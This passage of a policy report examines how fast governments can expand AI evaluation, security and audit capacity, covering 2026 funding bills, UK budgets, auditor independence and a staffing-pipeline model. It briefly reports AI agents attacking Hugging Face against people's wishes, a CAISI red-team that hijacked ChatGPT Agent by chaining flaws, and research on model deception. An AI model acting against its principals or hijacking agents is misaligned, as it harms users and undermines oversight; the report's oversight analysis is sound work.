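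Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June. A legal basis would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it recruit. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and $20 million is less than the president has already requested.

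Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than the appropriators' ceiling, which was $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its job. The committee did give the centre more work, including assessing AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

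Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that with $20 million the centre could do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private firms that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

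The two had not formally introduced the draft when Transformer wrote about it in the summer. Most Democrats thought its provision overriding state AI laws was too broad, and their opposition left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, has said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million.

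### Britain and the EU over the same months

Britain's response was slower but included money for its existing testers. Its October budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The announcement came about six months after Mythos and three months after the Hugging Face disclosure. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites to protect themselves from flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

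How much faster AISI can grow depends on how many years the government spreads the £120 million over. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, about 60 per cent of the institute's existing budget. Over two years, it would add £60 million a year, about 90 per cent. Either way, the institute still has to find and train people, so the new money will not produce many extra evaluations until well into 2027.

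The same budget created several new bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act against people's wishes, such as the attack on Hugging Face. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports a total of more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for work on AI and biological threats. Some of these bodies will start from scratch, and they will probably compete with AISI for the same few specialists.

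The biological programme will also get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This lets researchers start work sooner but makes them depend on two of the companies whose models the government tests. techUK, a trade association, had lobbied for the AISI increase and called it a "welcome win".

Britain had also brought its testers closer to decision-makers without moving its institute. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, as the institute's interim director. AISI has no more power than CAISI to compel companies, but according to Transformer it has more influence across government and works closely with the national cyber security agency. Part of that influence may come from its size, since it has more than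 three times as many staff as CAISI.

The EU gained the most legal authority during these months, but not because of the shocks. Legislators had already decided in 2024 that the new powers would begin in August 2026. Similarly, the expansion of the PAC-3 interceptor factory happened to finish just when Ukraine needed the missiles. The AI Office will still need enough people who can tell whether a developer's test results are sound.

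### How prepared other countries are

Few countries have made as much progress on AI testing as Britain or the United States. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing models, verifying companies' claims or holding anyone accountable. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

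The assessment has limits. It relies on published evidence, so it may overrate a testing body that has a public presence but finds little, and it may miss classified work like the NSA's. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published it, and the many contributors include Chinese developers such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. The finding that institutions have outpaced technical work is still plausible, because a government can found an institute by decree.

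AI incident reporting was among the weakest areas. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for companies to report failures and near misses. Without such arrangements, a government may learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face only when the developer or victim chooses to disclose it.

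## What AI evaluation, security and audit each need

A new AI institute needs specialists, computers, secure buildings, access to models and legal authority. Which of these runs short first depends on the work. Testing a model, protecting it from theft and checking whether a company keeps its promises require many of the same specialists but different kinds of access, so spending that relieves a shortage in one area may do little for the others.

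| | Evaluation | Security | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | test designers, plus experts in fields such as biology and hacking | security engineers, many with clearances | people who understand models, security and company management |
| Computing power | a few hundred advanced chips | similar, but inside a protected site | usually little |
| Secure premises | for classified tests | for any copy of a model's weights | often the developer's own offices |
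| Access | models with their safeguards removed | system designs and early versions | internal records, training data and staff |
| Methods | available, but soon out of date | mature for ordinary software, new for AI agents | no agreed criteria |
| Legal authority | to test a model before release | to make developers fix flaws | to demand records |
| Likely bottleneck | test designers | secure premises | access to records |

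A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model.

### Evaluation

An evaluator gives a model questions or tasks, tries different tools and instructions to get its best performance, and then interprets the results. Interpretation can be slow. The Institute for Progress notes that staff may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

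Tests also go out of date. METR, a non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. In early 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks, but its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to show where its abilities ended. METR could add harder tasks, but somebody has to write them and find out how long they take people.

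Even a precise test result may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to groups of agents.

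Skilled test designers are the likely bottleneck. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It had about 35 employees at the time. Its top advertised salary is more than two and a half times the $195,200 that the Institute for Progress assumes for a technical government post.

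Despite the shortage, Britain's AISI hired more than 100 technical staff within about two years. Some people will accept lower pay for public service or for access that few outsiders get. But AISI did much of this hiring when fewer organisations were looking for the same people, before the shocks of 2026.

Computing power is a smaller problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate leading models. Meta used 16,000 to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B.

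### Security

Some security work needs only a good team and early access. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new flaws. At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the team's mix of conventional cybersecurity and AI expertise, and lists the work among collaborations that improved the company's products.

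Holding a copy of a model is much harder. Some evaluations need the model's weights, and a government that keeps them has to protect them from other governments. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a site cut off from outside networks and built to Security Level 5, a RAND Corporation standard for resisting attacks by hostile states. It cites the view of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough, so finishing the site would first require new research.

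That makes secure premises the likely bottleneck for any security work that involves holding weights. Under the Federation's schedule, construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the programme, yet the centre is supposed to reach full capacity from month 18. To meet that schedule, the centre would have to be built very quickly or do its most sensitive work elsewhere. The Federation does suggest borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories at the start. This evidence is thin because it comes from a plan, not a completed site.

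Organizations that test AI models can themselves be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them run publicly available models at its expense, and that others later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body that held the weights of unreleased models would attract more capable attackers.

### Audit

An auditor has to find out what a company did, and can't learn that from a model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what this takes: records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, logs of decisions, and interviews with staff. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon reach level 2, where auditors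 see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at level 3 or 4.

Good access can lead reviewers to findings that are unfavorable to the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had seen some confidential material, and its original review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

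Later in the year, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic had said in August that its models were not yet speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, which is how much of the speed-up came from AI.

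The terms vary widely between developers. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but it can't block publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November with four outside assessors gave them less. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*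 (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Hiring more auditors won't produce better audits if access depends on what each company will tolerate. The EU can now legally demand information from developers, but it has barely had time to use this power. Still, voluntary access has improved. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with sharing more confidential information, and allowing it more editorial independence, than developers had in earlier outside evaluations.

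Auditing also has to be ongoing, because conclusions can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, conducting further reviews after a major release or incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically.

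### What the proposed budgets would buy

Two American proposals estimate the cost of a larger testing centre. The Federation of American Scientists wants a high-security site and a director who can warn the president directly of an AI emergency. The Institute for Progress priced a limited and a full version of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave to CAISI.

| Proposal | Set-up cost | Annual cost | What it pays for |
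|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited | none listed | $26 million | basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, full | none listed | $84 million | all the assigned tasks |
| Federation of American Scientists | $155–275 million | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff and a secure computing site |

Most of the money in the full Institute for Progress plan would go to staff. The plan allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running them and following AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing the results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. At the institute's figure of $350,000 per employee, those four items would pay for at most about 150 people. The other $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

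Computing is a surprisingly small share. The plan sets contractors at 10 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing at 8 per cent. If that base cost is *B*, then

*B* × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = $84 million,

so *B* is about $71 million and computing costs about $5.7 million a year.

The Institute for Progress expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move on from building tests to running them. That may be true of a test of whether a model repeats Chinese propaganda, but it seems optimistic for tests of what the most capable models can do, given how quickly Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew METR's tasks. If those tests need constant replacement, much of the $24.6 million is a permanent cost.

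The Federation's figures come to roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee, compared with about $0.6 million in the full Institute for Progress plan. The gap probably reflects the cost of running a high-security site. The Federation's plan is therefore the better guide to the cost of holding models securely, while the Institute for Progress plan is the better guide to the cost of testing them where they are.

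The Federation's centre and the Institute for Progress's plan are both cheap compared with weapons production. The most expensive version of the centre would cost $430 million to set up and run for a year, less than either estimate of what the Army spent on the Mesquite shell factory. But funding them would not create a right to see a developer's records. The Federation suggests only that the White House study whether existing laws are enough, and the Institute for Progress's plan relies on agreements with the companies for access to their private models.

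### How far the record of weapons production applies

AI oversight doesn't require building factories. A team that writes a good test can send it to every allied institute in an afternoon, whereas a shell factory in Texas doesn't raise output in Poland. Governments can also rent computers by the hour, so they don't face the wait for machine tools that held up American aircraft production in 1941.

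The need for secrecy limits how far governments can share tests and rely on rented computers. A developer that gets hold of a test can train its model to pass it, and the answer key to a test about biological weapons may itself be dangerous. Rented computers are unsuitable for the most sensitive work because the data centre's owner would have to be as secure as the government.

Several of the old obstacles remain. Test designers take as long to train as before, and AI specialists wait as long as anyone else for a Top Secret clearance. Dependence on a few companies may be a bigger problem for AI than for weapons. The Army found it hard to break with General Dynamics, its only American maker of shell bodies, but the company still wanted the Army's business. An AI developer, however, doesn't lose a sale by refusing an evaluator. Governments do have some leverage as customers, and Brundage and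 colleagues suggest requiring audits from developers who want public contracts.

AI oversight is harder to prepare in advance than a supply of missiles, because a government can't stockpile evaluations. Some missiles stay in service for forty years, but a test of this year's model reveals little about next year's. The nearest equivalent to an active production line is a team that keeps testing new models, with enough work between crises to stay skilled. Steady funding is therefore more valuable for AI testers than for many munitions.

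### Whether AI can replace the missing experts

The strongest evidence that AI could relieve the staff shortage comes from work that a computer can check. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, but an expert still has to decide whether the property is worth proving. For example, one proof rules out memory errors in certain test programs only for inputs up to a set size.

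AI agents have also done useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As with the proofs, the agents could tell from a score whether they were succeeding.

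AI models do much worse at judging what is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

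Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The investigators could not have reviewed as much material without AI, but they had to spend some of their time working out which of its findings to believe.

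Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluation takes an expert 20 days, with 12 spent writing code and running the model and 8 spent choosing what to measure and interpreting the results. If AI cuts the 12 days to 1 but the expert needs 2 days to check its work, the evaluation takes 11 days, and the team can complete about 1.8 times as many (20/11). Even if AI did its part instantly and needed no checking, the 8 days of judgement would limit the team to 2.5 times as many (20/8).

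A 1.8-fold gain in productivity would make 40 testers as productive as 72, but the same tools also speed up developers. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, the people testing its models may need to roughly double their productivity to keep up.

AI can also move the bottleneck from finding software flaws to fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed, though some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger. A government that used AI to find flaws faster would still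 need to help pay for repairs to keep the backlog from growing.

AI should therefore take over much of the coding, searching and checking within a few years, and it already does some of this work. It has not yet removed the need for the people METR finds so hard to hire. That could change quickly, as it has in mathematics, but a planner who assumes it will is making the same kind of bet the Army made at Mesquite. Here too, an institute could run a cheap trial in which AI and human teams evaluate the same model separately, and see what each missed before deciding how many people it could do without.

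### Private auditors as borrowed capacity

A government that can't hire enough experts can rely on private ones. The developers who signed the White House accord in September promised to engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and in December they agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
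|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | an external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | a published timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

The companies could meet the accord's deadline for auditors with a signature. They didn't agree on a date for completing an audit, and a completed audit is the closest thing here to accepted output. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

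Governments also have little outside capacity to borrow. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to the commentator thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and METR has six at Anthropic. A team of six at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, about as many as METR employed in total when Business Standard described its hiring trouble. Private evaluators can pay more than governments, so they may attract people a government would never get, but they also compete with governments for the same specialists.

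Brundage and colleagues would widen the pool of auditors by training academics and teaming specialist evaluators with large accounting, law and security firms. They argue that private firms should do most audits because governments struggle to keep experts and to match the industry's pace. A public body would set standards and could disqualify bad auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises American financial auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from this arrangement, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Even so, their point about government hiring is hard to dismiss given the record of 2025 and 2026.

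Large firms can bring conflicts of interest as well as staff. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The standard cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount how the firm overlooked signs of fraud rather than risk losing Enron as a client.

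Even a firm that only did audits would depend heavily on each developer. A common rule in other fields is that an auditor's independence is threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited only the accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get 16.7 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher threshold, and call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without the money coming through the companies they audit.

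METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies mainly on donations. But its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers supply the models and the computing time needed to test them. A company could therefore hamper METR's work by withholding either. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) describes other ties that critics have raised, including former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on METR's staff. Such ties are hard to avoid while so few people know how to do the work. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who now heads AI safety at the government's testing centre.

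Employees also have to feel free to talk to auditors, because an auditor with excellent access to documents can still miss what a worried engineer would have mentioned. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

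The United States can also draw on its federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for outside help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that some of them check the government's classified cyber tests, because under the June executive order the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a powerful model and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. They could relieve the shortage of secure premises sooner than a new site. But they would have to recruit people who know the most advanced models well from the same small group as everyone else.

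## A worked estimate of how fast AI oversight capacity could grow

Every plan to expand AI oversight draws on the same small group of specialists, so an estimate has to start with how quickly they arrive and how quickly they leave. They also need secure computers to work on and models to test. Whichever of the three allows the least work sets the total:

usable capacity = min(staff, secure computing, model access).

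Hiring more people therefore changes nothing while the existing staff have too few models to test.

Staff numbers follow a second rule. The trained staff next month are the trained staff this month, minus those who leave, plus the people the institute began recruiting one pipeline delay ago:

S(t + 1) = S(t) − D(t) + H(t − L).

The pipeline delay, *L*, is the number of months from starting to recruit someone to that person working unsupervised. Departures reduce *S* immediately, but new recruits don't add to it until *L* months after recruitment starts.

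Suppose getting money takes 2 months, hiring 4, clearance 6 and training 3. If each step waits for the one before, the first new specialist is ready after 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 15 months. If recruits train while they wait for clearance, the total is 2 + 4 + max(6, 3) = 12 months. Shortening the training would then save no time, because recruits would still be waiting for clearance.

### Using recorded durations

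Those numbers are invented. The next table replaces them, where possible, with times that governments have achieved or reported.

| Step, in months | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Hiring, up to the first day at work | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Full clearance, counted from the accepted offer | 2.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Training | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total, if recruits train during clearance | 7 | 15 | 29 |

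The fast figure for money comes from the emergency funds for Stinger missiles. The central figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was promised more money six months after Mythos. The slow figure is roughly how long CAISSI will have waited for money if Congress passes a stopgap budget that lasts until the end of March 2027.

For hiring time, the central figure is the US federal average of about 100 days, which has barely changed in years. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* puts it at 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than in 2021. The fast figure is the 48 days that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported using a different measure, and the slow figure is Canada's 242 days.

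The training times are assumptions, because nobody has a good figure for AI testers.

Clearance takes months but doesn't lengthen the total in any of the three cases, because recruits train while they wait. In the central case, a recruit accepts an offer around month 8, gets a Top Secret clearance around month 13 and finishes training in month 15. A slower clearance might not add time either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a GAO finding that the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. At that speed, the clearance would arrive just before training ended. But recruits can train while they wait only if they can learn on unclassified models. If training has to wait for clearance, they are ready around month 19.

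Clearances could become much faster. The agency that investigates applicants has said that AI is taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An agency official described using AI for many small decisions and passing the result to a human. That could speed up the investigation without shortening adjudication, the longer stage for contractors. The agency also has a poor record with new technology. EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up* reports testimony that the agency's vetting software, originally due in 2019, may not be finished until fiscal 2028.

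For now, prospective hires still have to wait for clearance. CISA, the cyber defence agency, had roughly 250 of them waiting in September as it tried to rebuild after the 2025 cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### The three functions

Evaluation is the only area where people are the slowest input to obtain. Security work that involves holding a model's weights also needs a protected site, and an audit that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill needs a legal right to records. The next table shows how long an existing institute would take to get its first new capacity in evaluation, security and auditing.

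| Months from the decision | Fast | Central | Slow | Slowest input in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 7 | 15 | 29 | people |
| Security, including holding weights | 7 | 30 | 42 | the secure site |
| Audit | 7 | 15 | 39 | people and the law, equally |

The fast case for security relies on borrowed facilities. The Federation of American Scientists wants the American centre to get interim access to the Energy Department's classified computers within six months, before any of the new staff would be ready. A new site takes far longer. Under the Federation's plan, construction would start 12 to 18 months after the decision. Rheinmetall built its Unterlüß shell factory in 15 months, and the Mesquite factory took 18 months from contract to opening ceremony. The central case therefore assumes that construction starts in month 15 and takes 15 months. The slow case assumes that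 it starts in month 18 and takes 18 months, plus a six-month delay because the money is late.

Shell factories are a crude comparison for secure computing sites. A room for a few hundred chips is much smaller than a factory, but nobody is known to have built one to the standard the Federation wants. The Federation warns that if the centre held the weights of advanced models anywhere else, the risk of theft would be unacceptable.

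In the fast case for audit, developers let auditors in voluntarily, as Anthropic has done with METR. In the central case, a new law takes 15 months to pass, as the EU's regulation on joint weapons purchases did. The slow case adds two years, the time the EU's AI Act gave developers before the Commission could use its new powers over them.

The Federation's own timetable is more ambitious about hiring, with 80 to 150 technical staff recruited between months 12 and 18, or 13 to 25 a month. Britain's institute, probably the fastest-growing body of its kind, added 4 to 6 a month as it went from about 30 technical staff to 100.

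### Borrowing, enlarging or founding

The table below follows evaluation staff from three starting points, using the central durations.

| Trained staff | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow two private teams of six | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Enlarge an institute of 40 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 50 | 75 |
| Found an institute | 0 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 21 |

Borrowing is by far the fastest option. A small Pentagon contract typically takes a month to award, and the estimate allows two more months to agree what the testers may see, so they start in month 3. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a similar one would finish before month 6. METR published its findings in November, a month after Anthropic formally agreed to the assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, so the 11 weeks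 of work must have begun before that agreement.

The borrowed capacity then stops growing, because few such teams exist. Twelve people would be about a third of METR's staff. Even at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress assumes for a government specialist, the twelve would cost $4.2 million, more than 40 per cent of CAISI's appropriation. If they needed new Top Secret clearances, they might not start classified work until month 11.

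The estimate assumes that the enlarged institute recruits five people a month once it has money, in line with Britain's record. It also assumes that the institute loses 1.5 per cent of its trained staff each month, or about 17 per cent a year, which is roughly the American rate in 2025. beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, summarising a GAO report, gives nearly 378,000 departures from 22 large agencies that year, about one worker in six, and only about 127,000 hires. Although that was an unusually bad year for the civil service, AI testers also have unusually good job offers elsewhere. The estimate leaves out newcomers who quit. The Federation of American Scientists counted 33,802 civil servants who quit before completing a year in fiscal 2023.

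The institute shrinks for 14 months before its first recruits finish training, and the staff count understates the problem because somebody has to teach them. If each trainee takes up half of one experienced person's week, the time left for testing falls much further:

| Enlarged institute | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 40 | 37 | 33 | 32 | 50 | 75 |
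| Equivalent staff left for testing | 40 | 37 | 23 | 17 | 35 | 60 |

By month 14 the institute can do less than half the testing it did at the start, and it doesn't pass its original level until month 20. Teaching in classes would reduce the drop, and trainees would do some useful work before they finished. Still, a minister who announces an expansion should expect fewer evaluations in its first year. Borrowed testers are probably most useful during this period, because they can cover urgent work while the permanent staff teach.

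CAISSI would start from a weaker position than this invented institute. It has perhaps 30 to 40 staff of all kinds, and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reports that staff have left and that it has no permanent leader.

The founding case assumes that six experienced people start in month 9 and that each trains one newcomer every six months. Britain had more than 30 technical staff 13 months after announcing its taskforce, compared with the six this estimate would give. Part of the gap is because Britain's figure counts everyone on the payroll, trained or not. But Britain also avoided the six-month wait by announcing £100 million on the first day, and it hired people who already knew the field instead of relying on six founders to train them. A government that can commit money immediately and hire experts should ignore the founding row and plan on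 something closer to Britain's record. A government starting now will face more competition for those experts than Britain did in 2023.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption for the enlarged institute and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | First new testers ready in month | Trained staff in month 24 |
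|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money | 6 months | 2 to 12 | 11 to 21 | 91 to 47 |
| Hiring time | 3 months | 2 to 8 | 14 to 20 | 79 to 52 |
| Training time | 6 months | 3 to 9 | 13 to 18 | 83 to 61 |
| Recruits | 5 a month | 5 to 2 | 15 | 75 to 47 |
| Departures | 1.5% a month | 0.5% to 3% | 15 | 84 to 63 |
| Clearance | 5 months | 2.5 to 8 | 15 to 16 | 75 to 70 |

The wait for funding changes the estimate most, by ten months and 44 people, because its length is the least predictable. Some governments have found money within weeks, while the American centre has been waiting since April. A month's delay in funding, hiring or training has about the same effect, leaving the institute with four or five fewer trained people by month 24.

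Hiring fewer recruits matters almost as much. At two a month instead of five, the institute has 47 trained people after two years, only seven more than it started with, because most of the newcomers replace people who left. The table doesn't include a higher rate because, at ten a month, the institute would have only about 32 teachers for 60 trainees.

Faster clearances alone would barely help evaluation, but the current wait for clearances limits how much time shorter training can save. If training took three months instead of six, recruits would finish in month 12 but wouldn't get their clearances until month 13. Faster clearances would help much more if most of the work were classified from the first day, as it is at the NSA.

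For the other two functions, security and audit, the inputs with the largest effect are not in the staffing table. Borrowing a secure site instead of building one cuts the central case for security from 30 months to 15, more than any change to hiring could save. For audit, the result can move from month 15 to month 39 depending on when the law takes effect. Without that law, auditors recruited in the first year could spend the next two relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

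### What kind of bound this is

The fast case is an estimate of the shortest plausible time for a government with a similar starting base. An institute could beat it, for example by hiring an entire private team or finding a much quicker way to train people. But anyone who promises to beat it needs to explain which step will be shorter than before, and why.

Seven months is also harder to achieve than any one of its steps. The estimate combines the fastest funding, from an American missile order, with the fastest hiring, from a department that runs hospitals, and no single programme has managed both. If each of the three steps had an independent one-in-five chance of matching its fastest precedent, all three would do so once in 125 attempts. The steps probably aren't fully independent, because a crisis that frees money may also make agencies hire faster, so the true odds should be better.

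The starting base matters as much as the speed of each step. The seven-month figure applies to an institute that already has trained testers, working agreements with developers and somebody to run recruitment. A government that has none of these can't use it, just as the Stinger's manufacturer couldn't match the PAC-3's growth.

Building capacity could take longer than the slow case, or fail entirely. Mesquite had produced nothing acceptable 40 months after its contract, and the FBI abandoned its first case-management system. Averages of past durations leave out such failures. If 30 per cent of attempts never deliver, half of all attempts will have delivered only when about 71 per cent (50/70) of the successful ones have. A planner who wants an even chance of being ready by a certain date therefore needs to allow more than the median time of past successes.

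The central case of 15 months also assumes that every step goes about as well as a typical recorded one and that nobody cancels the expansion, so it does not mean there is a 50 per cent chance of finishing by then.

### Compared with the pace of AI

A 15-month wait would be tolerable if models stayed much the same in the meantime. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Over 15 months that compounds to

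13^(15/12) ≈ 25.

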